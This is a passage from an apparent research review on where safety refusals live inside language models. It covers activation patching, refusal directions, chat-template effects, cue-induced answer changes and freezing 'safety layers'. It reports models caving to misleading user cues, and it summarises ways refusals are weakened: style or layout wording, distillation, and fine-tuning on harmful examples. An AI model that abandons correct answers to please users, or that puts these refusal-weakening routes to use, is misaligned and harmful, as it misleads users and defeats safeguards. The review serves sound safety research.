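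At each step, Chen and colleagues ran the DPO model on the text so far, saved the activations of the selected neurons, and ran the other model with those values in place. They added the next token to the text and repeated the process until the reply was complete. Patching only the first token would not have been enough, because a reply can become unsafe later.

They patched the 20,000 neurons with the highest change scores (3% to 6% of the neurons in each model) and report that this restored over 90% of the DPO model's safety performance. A separate model scored the replies, and lower scores meant safer replies. The 90% appears to be the patched score divided by the DPO score, which includes safety the recipient already had. By that measure, the conversation-tuned Mistral reached 56% on the BeaverTails prompts before any patch. The table instead gives recovery as a share of the gap between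 the unpatched recipient and the DPO model, calculated from their scores.

| Model | Before patch, BeaverTails | After patch | DPO model | Recovery, BeaverTails | Recovery, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% | 82% |
| Gemma 7B | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% | 71% |

These effects are still large for such a small share of the neurons, and they extend to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that the researchers did not use to select the neurons. Recovery on BeaverTails was lower, at 63% to 67%, when the recipient was the base model. The base model lacks conversation training as well as safety training, so it differed more from the safety-trained model.

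Patching the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect. But random neurons' activations differ less between the models, so patching them changes the network less.

Chen and colleagues applied a training method called (IA)³ only to the MLPs, so any change from training had to begin there. (IA)³ leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a multiplier for each activation it covers. This kept each neuron's role comparable between checkpoints, which makes the patches easier to interpret. But because training could not alter the attention heads' own weights, the study can't show whether ordinary safety training would also act mainly through MLP neurons.

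The name "safety neurons" may also suggest too much specialisation. These neurons carry much of what safety training changed in these models, but many of them also had high scores when the researchers looked for neurons that matter for helpfulness. Setting the shared neurons to the values that suit helpfulness made the models less safe, and setting them to the values that suit safety made the models less helpful.

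### The refusal direction before and after training

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several base models with their post-trained versions. It found that post-training changed the direction that represents refusal but did not change where factual knowledge is stored.

To test knowledge, Du and colleagues asked models to judge statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and patched in internal states from a matching true statement about Paris. When they did this within each version of Llama-3.1-8B, the patches worked at nearly the same layers and positions across versions, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher. These correlations mainly reflect the strongest sites, because the researchers set every effect in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing.

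They then patched states between versions in both directions. States from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained models, but states from the post-trained models often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude from both results that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and adds new ones in the same places.

For refusal, they computed a mean-difference direction in each model, as Arditi and colleagues had done, and added it to the activations of other versions of the model. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B models refused harmless requests with the direction added. Without it, they almost never refused such requests.

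| Source of the direction | Added to base | Added to SFT | Added to Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| SFT (supervised fine-tuning) | – | 100% | 98% |
| Instruct | – | – | 100% |

The base model refused 21% of harmful requests without any intervention, and its own direction could make it refuse most harmless ones, so it had some ability to refuse before safety training. Safety training did more than strengthen that direction, since the base direction had little effect in the Instruct model and a low cosine similarity with the directions from both tuned models.

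Du and colleagues say that the base direction generally doesn't transfer to the tuned models. That holds for Instruct, but the 85% in the SFT model is an exception. Both models still refused at least 95% of harmful requests after the base direction was removed. So in the SFT model, the base direction was enough to produce refusals but not necessary for them.

The SFT model in the table is Tülu, which other developers fine-tuned from the same base as Meta's Instruct model. Because Tülu is not an earlier stage of Instruct, the table doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning kept the old direction and later training replaced it. The two models differ in both their data and their stages of training, and either difference could explain the contrast between 85% and 8%.

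Du and colleagues chose the most effective layer and token position for each direction. If those choices differed between models, that alone could explain the low cosine similarity. Comparing the directions from all the models at each layer and position would avoid this problem.

Du and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the direction from an Instruct model did work in its base model. The base model's later layers can apparently turn a suitable signal into a refusal, even though its early layers rarely produce a strong enough one. Whole-layer patches on harmful requests could test this. Recovery should rise before the layer where the direction is strongest if training mainly changed how the signal is produced, and after that layer if training mainly changed the response to it.

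### Different training objectives

Developers can teach refusal in several ways, and the choice may affect which model components produce refusals. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with three objectives: ordinary SFT, ORPO (a form of preference optimisation), and reasoning-augmented fine-tuning (Ra-SFT), which adds written reasoning before each safety decision.

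Nguyen and colleagues patched between harmful and harmless prompts within each trained model, not between checkpoints, and then compared the results. The table shows the components with the largest effects. A positive number means that the component promotes refusal.

| Model | SFT | Ra-SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | A head in layer 30 (−0.33) | MLP in layer 31 (+0.90) | Spread over several MLPs |
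| Gemma | All tested components similar (about +0.24 to +0.47) | MLPs in layers 39 (−0.44) and 37 (+0.25) | All tested components similar (about +0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen | Late MLPs promote refusal | MLP in layer 31 (−0.36) | MLP in layer 32 (+0.48) |

Ra-SFT differed from the other methods in all three models. SFT and ORPO also produced refusal directions that were more similar to each other than to Ra-SFT's. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training objective shapes how a model computes refusal, and that reasoning produces a distinct kind of computation.

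Part of that difference may come from the measurement. The Ra-SFT versions of Gemma and Qwen wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers removed this text to identify refusals. Because this reasoning can determine whether the model refuses, components that matter at the end of the prompt may play a different role in Ra-SFT models than in SFT models, even if both eventually refuse in the same way.

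The training data also differed between objectives. SFT and Ra-SFT used 16,000 general instructions and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs paired replies, so Nguyen and colleagues built a separate set of 11,179 prompts from the safety data. The differences between ORPO and the other two could therefore come from its larger share of safety prompts as well as its objective.

The search also favoured late layers. Nguyen and colleagues first patched the residual stream at each layer, kept the five layers with the largest effects, and looked for important heads and MLPs only there. As with patches between checkpoints, a patch near the end carries over almost everything that earlier layers computed. The effect peaked in late layers in all nine models, but this is only weak evidence of where the refusal began. Selecting layers by the *increase* in effect would have reduced the bias against earlier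 components.

Some of the rankings were also unstable. When the researchers resampled their prompts, the rank correlation for components was 0.93 in the Gemma Ra-SFT model but only 0.45 for SFT and 0.39 for ORPO. Low values are unsurprising where components have similar effects, since small changes can reorder them. The same Gemma ORPO model also refused 18 of 256 harmless prompts in one of two runs but not the other. Training each model with several random seeds would show whether results differ more between objectives than between training runs with the same objective.

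The results still give reason to avoid general statements such as "attention heads carry refusal". In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects under all three objectives, while in Llama the balance between MLPs and attention heads changed with the objective. A site found in one checkpoint may not be the main site in another, even when both started from the same base model.

### Changed weights, changed activations and changed behaviour

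A component can rank high on one of three quantities and low on the others: how much its weights changed, how much its activations differ between checkpoints, and how much that difference affects behaviour. Studies of training often treat these quantities as if they were the same.

If training changes a weight matrix by $\Delta W$, the matrix's output on input $x$ changes by $\Delta W x$. Even a large $\Delta W$ doesn't change the output on harmful requests if they never produce inputs in the directions it affects, so a small $\Delta W$ that acts on strong inputs can matter much more.

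Activations can also differ at a layer whose weights have not changed at all, because earlier layers send it different inputs. Write $h_D$ and $h_R$ for the inputs to layer $\ell$ in the donor and the recipient. The difference in the layer's output splits into two parts:

$$D_\ell(h_D) - R_\ell(h_R) = \underbrace{D_\ell(h_R) - R_\ell(h_R)}_{\text{changed weights}} + \underbrace{D_\ell(h_D) - D_\ell(h_R)}_{\text{changed inputs}}$$

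Researchers can measure the first part by giving both versions of the layer the recipient's input. Neither part shows whether the difference affects refusal, since it may have no effect on later components. Chen and colleagues' change scores and the distances in Chaudhury's regression measure differences in activations, so connecting either measure with behaviour required patching.

*Weight Patching* (2026) makes a related distinction between the source of a specialised behaviour and the places where it takes effect. According to the paper, patching activations from a specialised model into its base model finds where the relevant information takes effect, which may be a component that routes or gathers information produced by others. To find the source, researchers can exchange weights instead. Copying one layer's weights from the donor leaves the recipient's earlier layers unchanged, so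 the result can't include improvements that came from the donor's earlier layers. But a layer may need those earlier changes to have any effect, like layer 11 in the reverse version of the invented example.

Comparing the weights directly is the search method that takes the least effort. It needs no prompts and covers the whole network, so it can rule out components that training left alone, as it would the attention weights in the study of safety neurons. But full fine-tuning usually changes nearly everything a little, and the comparison doesn't show which changes relate to safety rather than to the rest of post-training. To identify those, researchers would have to swap the most changed components between the checkpoints and test the resulting models on harmful and harmless requests.

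*Crosscoders* search the activations instead. A crosscoder is a small network that learns one dictionary of features from two models at once. Minder and colleagues used this approach in 2025 to compare a base model with its chat version. In outline, it reads both models' activations at the same token, $h_B$ and $h_C$, and computes a list of feature strengths $f$, most of them zero:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(A_B h_B + A_C h_C + b), \qquad \hat h_B = W_B f, \qquad \hat h_C = W_C f$$

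Training adjusts the matrices $A$ and $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the reconstructions $\hat h_B$ and $\hat h_C$ match the real activations, with a penalty for using many features. Each feature has one column in $W_B$ and one in $W_C$, which give its direction in each model. If the columns are about equally long, both models have the feature. If the column for the base model is close to zero, the feature seems to be new in the chat model. If both are long but point in different directions, the models may encode the same feature differently.

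A crosscoder lets researchers look for changes they hadn't thought to test, such as separate features for detecting harm and for apologising. But the penalty can shrink a weak column to zero, which makes a shared feature look new. The crosscoder also learns to reconstruct activations rather than behaviour, so it may miss a small difference that affects refusal and highlight a large one that doesn't.

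A feature that seems new in the chat model is only a candidate for what safety training changed. Researchers could remove it from the chat model on harmful requests and add it to the base model on harmless ones, using features of similar strength as controls in both cases. If only the chat model's behavior changes, training probably changed the components that use the feature as well as those that produce it.

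## Separating the effect of the chat template from the effect of training

The choice of prompt format can change the result of a comparison between a base model and its safety-trained version. If both models receive a chat prompt, their answers may differ because training changed how the model treats the request, or only because the base model can't interpret the template's markers. Running each model with and without the chat template gives four combinations.

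| | Plain text | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Familiar format | Unfamiliar markers |
| Tuned model | Outside the format it was tuned on | Normal use |

The difference between the rows is the effect of training in one format, and the difference between the columns is the effect of format in one model. If training has a different effect in each format, training and format *interact*, and researchers who use only chat prompts will attribute the whole difference between the models to training.

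### Hints that change an answer

The most thorough experiment of this kind studies misleading hints rather than refusal. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a *cue*, which is text that points to a wrong option without real evidence for it. The four types of cue were a user saying "I think the answer is B," a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and a worked example that gives the same question a wrong label. A model *caves* if it answers correctly without the cue but chooses the cued option with it.

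The table gives caving rates for six base models and their tuned versions. Each rate covers only the prompts that both versions answered correctly without the cue.

| Model | Base, plain | Tuned, plain | Base, chat | Tuned, chat | Prompts (plain / chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.9% | 62.4% | 0.0% | 62.2% | 93 / 37 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.5% | 25.1% | 2.0% | 37.3% | 207 / 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1% | 58.4% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 173 / 40 |
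| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8% | 19.3% | 45.9% | 14.5% | 254 / 207 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.8% | 7.8% | 20.5% | 14.8% | 294 / 88 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.1% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 77.4% | 142 / 31 |

In chat format, training seems to make the Gemma, Llama and OLMo models cave far more. In plain text, training makes Llama and the larger Gemma cave less, and makes no significant difference in the smaller Gemma. OLMo still caves more after training in plain text, but by 10 points rather than 58, and this increase is no longer significant when the researchers score written answers instead of the logits of the option letters.

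The chat comparison is misleading because four of the six base models answered only 11% to 16% of chat prompts correctly without a cue, so they had few correct answers to abandon when a cue was added. Those few may also have been accidental. A model that picked the same letter for every question would sometimes be right and would never change its answer in response to a cue, which would explain the zeros in the table.

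Plain text isn't a perfect standard either, since it is an unusual format for the tuned models. For the base models in plain text, the most probable letter matched the written answer on only 60% to 93% of prompts. But scoring the written answers instead did not reverse any of the plain-text changes.

### Whether training built the heads

To find the attention heads responsible for caving, Gupta and colleagues replaced each head's output at the last prompt token with its output from the run without the cue. They then replaced the outputs of the eight most effective heads together on held-out prompts. In the tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, this reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers, while random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. Llama's 92% is probably a little high, because a fifth of its test prompts had also been used to select the heads. In Qwen2.5-14B,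 the top eight heads reversed only 44%.

The four cue types largely share these heads. In the two models tested, heads chosen using three cue types reversed 60% to 98% of the changes caused by the fourth. Gupta and colleagues call some heads "readers" because these heads attend most to the letter of the cued option. Other heads, which they call "writers", attend mostly elsewhere, but patching them reverses many answers.

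To test whether training had stored cue-following in these heads, the researchers copied the query and output weights of three reader heads and three writer heads from the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, into a model tuned from it, the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3. After the change, the tuned model chose the cued option on 81% to 82% of prompts, compared with 80% before. The rates in this and the next few experiments cover all cued prompts in a fixed set, including questions the model can't answer.

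Finding no change in behavior after copying weights proves little unless copying weights can change behavior, so Gupta and colleagues also copied weights in the other direction. Putting the SFT model's first 12 layers into the base model raised its rate of following cues in chat format from 21% to 90%, and its accuracy without cues from 3% to 72%. The six heads are in layers 15 to 20, so they still had the base model's weights. This control may be better evidence than the main test because it shows that the base model's own later layers can produce full cue-following once the early layers process a chat prompt as the SFT model's do.

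### What activates the heads in chat format

Very little training is enough to produce caving in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 generic assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. They repeated this with three samples of examples, and the resulting models chose the cued option on 86% to 94% of chat prompts. The full SFT model, trained on 939,000 examples, did so on 80%. Patching the eight heads found earlier reversed 54% to 73% of these new models' changed answers, while patching random heads reversed at most 3%. Even training on 200 examples of code raised the rate of choosing the cued option to 81% to 91%.

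These examples did not train the models to agree with users, so cue-following in chat format can be a side effect of learning to answer in that format. Without a cue, the new models answered 48% to 54% of questions correctly, compared with 73% for the SFT model, and this gap may inflate their cue-following rates. But on prompts chosen without regard to any model's answers, the cue raised the probability of the cued option by about 0.47 in both the briefly tuned model and the SFT model.

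The researchers also changed only the base model's context, not its weights. They put eight turns of generic dialogue before each question, either as chat turns with user and assistant markers or as question-and-answer pairs without those markers. The words are the same in both versions, so any difference in the results is a format effect in the strict sense. The table gives results on 383 prompts.

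| Condition | Correct without cue | Cue's effect on the probability of the cued option |
|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 48% | +0.31 |
| Base, chat, no dialogue | 3% | +0.06 |
| Base, chat, dialogue without roles | 14% | +0.04 |
| Base, chat, dialogue with roles | 25% | +0.14 |
| SFT, chat | 56% | +0.47 |

Part of the difference between the two dialogue versions could come from accuracy, since the model answered more questions correctly when the dialogue had roles. On 41 prompts that it answered correctly after either version, it caved on 46% with roles and on none without. Gupta and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the prompts come from only 11 questions. In Gemma-2-2B, the rates were 17% and 0%. The markers alone may not be enough to make a model cave. When the researchers used chat turns in which the user states a wrong fact, the base model almost never chose either the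 correct or the cued option.

### Two checkpoints with the same template

Comparing successive stages of post-training largely avoids the problem, because both checkpoints can already use the template. Gupta and colleagues compared DPO checkpoints with the same models after the final reinforcement learning stage. The cue's effect on the probability of the cued option grew in 12 of 13 tests, by 0.009 to 0.116. The exception was a 70B model whose weights had barely changed.

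For both Tülu 3 8B and OLMo-2-7B, they then ran each of the two checkpoints with the other's *attention patterns* (how much each head attends to each token) in six middle layers, leaving the rest of its computation unchanged. For cues in which the user suggests an answer, this closed 61% to 73% of the gap between the checkpoints, in both directions. The changed attention therefore accounts for most of that gap. But attention patterns also depend on the weights in earlier layers, so training may have changed the attention through those weights.

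Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that the middle layers must move the gap more than twice as far as any control set that contained neither middle nor reader layers. In Tülu, two random control sets initially failed this test by closing 63% to 74% of the gap. Both included layer 17, which holds the main writer head.

The researchers then drew 20 new random sets for each model that also avoided the writer's layer, and none widened or narrowed the gap by as much as 30%. In Tülu, the middle layers alone closed 72% to 73% of the gap, the writer's layer alone 64% to 68%, and the two together 88% to 89%. Because these effects overlap heavily, much of the change probably passes from the middle layers through the writer's layer. But the researchers noticed the role of layer 17 on the same prompts they used for the new controls, so a test on fresh prompts would be stronger.

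The swap also closed 48% to 78% of the gap in three of four tests with new cue types. But in the first run of those tests, one random set in Tülu reached 47%, above the preset limit of 30%. The paper lists 13 rules in all that its experiments did not meet.

Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. On open questions, patching the cue-following heads reversed only 16% of changed answers in Gemma-2-2B and 7% in Llama-3.1-8B, where random heads reversed up to 5%. Refusals are also free-form text, so researchers can reuse this study's design but shouldn't assume that refusal works through similar heads.

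### Refusal at the template tokens

Several studies connect refusal with the tokens between the user's request and the model's reply. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, propose that safety-trained models rely too heavily on information gathered at these tokens to determine whether a request is harmful. They call this "template-anchored safety alignment". To test it, they measured models' attention and found that it tends to shift from the request to the template when the request is harmful.

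Attention weights don't show that the decision depends on the template tokens. The patching experiment with bombs and pies gives more direct evidence, because a patch at a template token was enough to make Llama-2 treat a pie as dangerous. But information about the request has to reach the end of the prompt in any format, so a model would rely somewhat on the final tokens even without a template.

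In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed the template tokens that follow the request. The share of harmful requests refused fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2-7B, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3-8B, and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2-7B. Each model kept most of its refusals, although Llama-3 lost more than a third. These tokens also mark the end of the user's turn, so without them a model might continue the request instead of answering it. The phrase-matching score would count this as a failure to refuse.

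Zhao and colleagues also studied what the model represents at the end of the request and at the end of the template. Most harmful requests get refused and most harmless ones get answered, so a difference between the two groups could reflect harm or refusal. They separated these with the model's mistakes, namely harmful requests that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. At each position, they calculated

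$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

where $h$ is the residual stream for one of these mistakes and each $\mu$ is the average for a group that the model handled correctly. A positive $s$ means that the state is closer to the refused harmful requests. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered mostly had a positive $s$, so the states there follow harmfulness. At the last template token, $s$ was mostly negative for the same requests, so the states there follow refusal. In Llama-2, this second pattern appeared only in later layers.

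To test this causally, the researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. They asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. Adding the harmfulness direction changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

The two directions clearly have different effects, but this result doesn't show that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. "No" is a kind of refusal, so the refusal direction might make that word more likely and hide a change in the judgement. Asking the model to answer with one of two arbitrary letters would remove this overlap. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) adapts the test by changing activations only at the tokens of the embedded request, so it doesn't act directly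 on the position where the model predicts its answer.

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to comply with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score at the end of the request hardly changed, and the paper reports a similar result for the refusal representation. These small changes therefore don't explain the new behaviour, which may come from later layers that respond differently to the same signals.

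Inserting template tokens in the middle of a reply can help separate the effect of their identity from the effect of their position. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) inserted the assistant header, the tokens that normally introduce the model's reply, partway through harmful and harmless replies. They trained linear probes on the residual stream to distinguish the harmful replies from the harmless ones. Probes on the header tokens were over 99.5% accurate across several model families and did better than probes on the last generated token. In Llama-3.1-8B, header tokens also gave a clearer signal than an inserted line break, so the signal does not come only from adding a new token.

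The header also affects behaviour, since inserting it often made a model refuse to continue a harmful reply. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to safety training that repeatedly paired the header with refusals. But all their models had been through post-training, so the comparison can't show what that training added. Using the same probe on a base model would help. If it were equally accurate there, the header might simply be where models summarise earlier text. If it were less accurate, the cause could still be the base model's unfamiliarity with the header. To rule that out, researchers would need a base model that had learned the template from harmless examples.

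### Style, layout and the format used in training

Safety-trained models can also refuse less often when a harmful request specifies a style for the answer. In *When Style Breaks Safety* (ICLR 2026), Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) removed the wording about style from 2,134 harmful requests drawn from seven benchmarks. Of 36 models, 32 complied more often with the original requests than with the shortened ones. Removing that wording can leave a topic without a clear instruction to comply with, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Xiao and colleagues found the same effect in a separate experiment with synthetic style wording.

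Models that attended more to the style wording tended to show a larger effect, with a rank correlation of 0.46, but this doesn't show that attention causes the effect. Fine-tuning provides stronger evidence. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless examples that asked for lists or for poems. Each resulting model complied more with harmful requests in the style of its own training data, and the effect grew with the proportion of such data. Training and format interact here, because the same training weakened refusals much more in one style than in another.

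*Multi-Axis Refusal Modulation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), an unreviewed Zenodo preprint, reports a similar effect for layout. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused harmful requests less often in several configuration formats than in ordinary prose with the same words. XML was an exception, so structure alone is not enough to lower refusals. Shifting activations along the average difference between the configuration formats and prose also lowered refusals, and larger shifts lowered them more. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the usual refusal directions, but it may still affect refusal through them because later layers can mix perpendicular directions. Measuring activations along the refusal directions in later layers after the shift would test this.

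In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) varied the template during training and always tested in chat format. They used *distillation*, which trains a small "student" model partly to match the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". The training data were harmless, but most students complied with more harmful requests after distillation, especially when trained in chat format. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the Gemma student complied with on one benchmark, SORRY-Bench. Before distillation, the share was 16.0%.

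| | Teacher, plain text | Teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Student, plain text | 19.2% | 16.9% |
| Student, chat format | 18.3% | 51.4% |

The large rise occurred only when both models used the chat template. Changing only the student's template had almost no effect, although Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main cause. In their Llama student, on another benchmark, compliance stayed near its starting level of 12% whenever the templates differed, and rose to 30% or 40% when both were plain or both were chat. Matching templates may simply let the student learn more from the teacher, both good and bad. Comparing how well the students learned the harmless task in each setting would test this explanation.

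Testing only in chat format creates the base-model problem in reverse. A student model trained in plain text may look safer because researchers didn't test it in the format where its behaviour changed most.

### Varying format, harmfulness and checkpoint together

A direct test for refusal would use two formats, matched harmful and harmless requests, and two checkpoints, which makes eight combinations. Let $m$ be the refusal margin, as in the comparison of checkpoints. For checkpoint $k$ and format $f$, the extra refusal that harmfulness causes is

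$$D_{k,f} = m_{k,f,\text{harmful}} - m_{k,f,\text{harmless}}$$

Subtracting the harmless requests removes a general tendency to refuse. The interaction of all three factors is then

$$I = (D_{\text{tuned, chat}} - D_{\text{base, chat}}) - (D_{\text{tuned, plain}} - D_{\text{base, plain}})$$

A positive $I$ means that training increases refusal of harmful requests more in chat format than in plain text. But that could happen because safety training tied refusal to the template, or because the base model couldn't read the template. Researchers could separate these explanations with a third checkpoint, made by fine-tuning the base model on a few hundred harmless chat examples with no refusals, as Gupta and colleagues did. The table gives invented values of $D$.

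| Checkpoint | Plain text | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 |
| Base with harmless chat examples | 1 | 2 |
| Safety-trained | 4 | 9 |

Compared with the original base model, training adds 9 points in chat format and 3 in plain text, so the interaction is 6. Compared with the base model that has learned the template, training adds 7 points in chat format and 3 in plain text, so the interaction is 4. Learning to use the template therefore accounts for 2 of the 6 points, and the rest of post-training accounts for the other 4. A study that used only chat format would not have separated any of these parts.

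Researchers could then look for the components behind the remaining 4 points by patching from the safety-trained model into the base model that has learned the template. Both models would receive the same prompt in each patch, so even the template tokens would line up. If $e_{f,h}$ is the change in margin from patching one component in format $f$ on requests of type $h$, the component's contribution to the interaction is

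$$(e_{\text{chat, harmful}} - e_{\text{chat, harmless}}) - (e_{\text{plain, harmful}} - e_{\text{plain, harmless}})$$

A component that raises the margin by 1 on every prompt contributes nothing to the interaction, because it makes the model refuse more on all prompts. One that adds 2 on harmful requests in both formats also contributes nothing, although it carries part of what training changed. A component that adds 3 only on harmful chat prompts contributes 3. To find where the interaction arises, researchers should patch single components or compare neighbouring layers, because a patch after the last layer reproduces nearly all of the interaction regardless of its source.

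Researchers have carried out parts of this design. Gupta and colleagues varied format and checkpoint and ran causal tests, but on cues rather than harmful requests. Du and colleagues compared refusals of harmful and harmless requests across checkpoints, but did not separate the effect of format. Xiao and colleagues varied the style of both training and testing, but measured only behaviour in that experiment. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) looked for safety-related heads with no template and with one simple template shared by all models. It deliberately left out each model's own template, where a link between refusal and the template would be easiest to find.

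The closest match by title is *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026), which proposes a "template-controlled difference-in-differences protocol". Such a protocol could remove the template's contribution to measured activation changes, but researchers would still need patching to show which changes affect refusal. Tülu 3 and OLMo-2 would be good starting models because their developers have released the base model and the checkpoint from each later training stage.

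## Whether a located site can be edited or protected

Research on factual knowledge gave an early reason to doubt that the component carrying a behaviour is the best place to change or protect it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the layers where a model seems to store a fact with the layers where researchers can best overwrite it.

The researchers studied 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, could complete correctly. They located each fact with *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject, such as "Paris", restored the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLPs, and measured how much the right answer's probability recovered. They then overwrote the fact with ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

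Edits did not work better at layers where tracing showed a stronger effect. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

Part of the reason is that ROME works well at every tested layer except the last, with the average edit achieving more than 96% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability. This left little variation for tracing to explain, and layer choice probably has a large influence mostly because the last layer differs from the rest. However, Hase and colleagues report similar results with other editing methods, measures of success and models. They also designed an editing task to match tracing closely, in which the edit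 had to restore the right answer on the noisy prompt. The tracing effect was related to success on this task, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better.

### Why finding, changing and protecting are different

Causal tracing finds activations that can restore an answer, but an edit only has to make some layer write a vector that outweighs the original answer. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at layer 9 can override a fact that layer 6 supplies, even though layer 6 is unchanged.

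A successful edit is weak evidence that a behaviour is located at the edited site. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, adapted alignment training to find the best possible edit at a given location. In their example, the evidence for one location at first looked strong, but the best edits at random locations could work as well as training the full model.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that localisation can help with editing, depending on the method used. An edit that misses the source of a fact can fail when the question or answer takes another format, because the model can still retrieve the fact by a different route. Edits to the components that first bring the fact into the residual stream were more robust.

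Protecting a behaviour is harder than editing it. An edit succeeds if one change at one site has the desired effect, but freezing a site protects a behaviour only if no change elsewhere can remove it. Patching a finished model shows how its current weights work, but doesn't test whether further training of the other weights could remove the behaviour.

### The safety-layers proposal

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) proposed freezing a few middle layers to keep fine-tuning from weakening a model's refusals. They consider these layers crucial for recognising malicious requests, and located them in two stages in each of four small chat models.

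They first compared the model's states at the last token of the template. At each layer, they measured the angle between the states for two ordinary requests, and the angle between the states for an ordinary request and a malicious one. The two angles were almost equal in the early layers. In the middle layers the second angle became larger than the first, and in later layers the gap levelled off. The layers where the gap grew fastest gave a rough location for the site.

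To find the exact boundaries of the safety layers, the researchers multiplied the weights in a range of layers by a constant close to 1 and counted how many harmless but suspicious-sounding requests, such as "How to kill the process," the model refused. They reasoned that strengthening safety layers should increase these mistaken refusals, while including unrelated layers should dilute the effect. Llama-2-7B-chat refused 268 requests when they strengthened layers 7 to 14, 297 for layers 6 to 14, and 189 for layers 5 to 14, so they chose layers 6 to 14.

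Base versions of three of the models showed no noticeable gap between the angles, so Li, Yao and colleagues conclude that safety training creates the safety layers. But an average angle can miss a difference that a probe would detect. In the relocation study described below, probes trained on three other base models separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as probes trained on the safety-trained versions.

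Freezing the weights of some layers is meant to keep those layers recognising malicious requests while the other layers learn the new task. However, the inputs to a frozen layer can still change, and later layers can learn to respond differently to its output.

In the proposal's own tests, freezing the safety layers worked well when the fine-tuning data contained no harmful requests. After fine-tuning on ordinary data, the share of 520 malicious questions that the models answered rose by an average of 3.5 percentage points with the safety layers frozen, compared with 25.5 points when all layers could change. On two datasets that contained no harmful requests but were designed to make models more compliant, the share rose by 3 to 4 points with the layers frozen and by about 58 points without freezing.

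Li, Yao and colleagues also mixed harmful examples into 1,000 ordinary ones. The table gives the share of malicious questions that two of the models answered after fine-tuning on this mix. Before fine-tuning, the shares were 1.4% for Llama-2 and 0.8% for Phi-3.

| Harmful examples added | Llama-2, nothing frozen | Llama-2, safety layers frozen | Phi-3, nothing frozen | Phi-3, safety layers frozen |
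|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26.0% | 7.9% | 59.4% | 8.1% |
| 100 | 53.7% | 25.6% | 90.7% | 23.3% |
| 200 | 93.5% | 68.3% | 98.8% | 78.8% |

Freezing helped in every case, but with 200 harmful examples both models were willing to answer most of the questions.

### Freezing the layers that patching identifies

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested whether patching can show which layers to protect. They fine-tuned six safety-trained checkpoints from four model families on up to 100 harmful requests with compliant replies. Training on 100 examples removed almost all explicit refusals.

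Lee and colleagues then patched each original model's full state at one layer into the damaged version, for the prompt and every generated token. Recovery rose abruptly with depth: in Llama-3.1-8B, patching at layer 12 restored refusals on at most 5% of harmful prompts, while patching at layer 15 restored them on 77% to 91%. They define the *transition depth* as the first measured layer where refusals reach half the rate obtained by patching the last layer. Its average ranged from 47% of the way through the network in Tülu 3 to 81% in Yi-1.5-9B. Patching in states from a harmless prompt restored refusals on at most 10% of prompts in Llama, so the recovery did not come merely from inserting undamaged activations.

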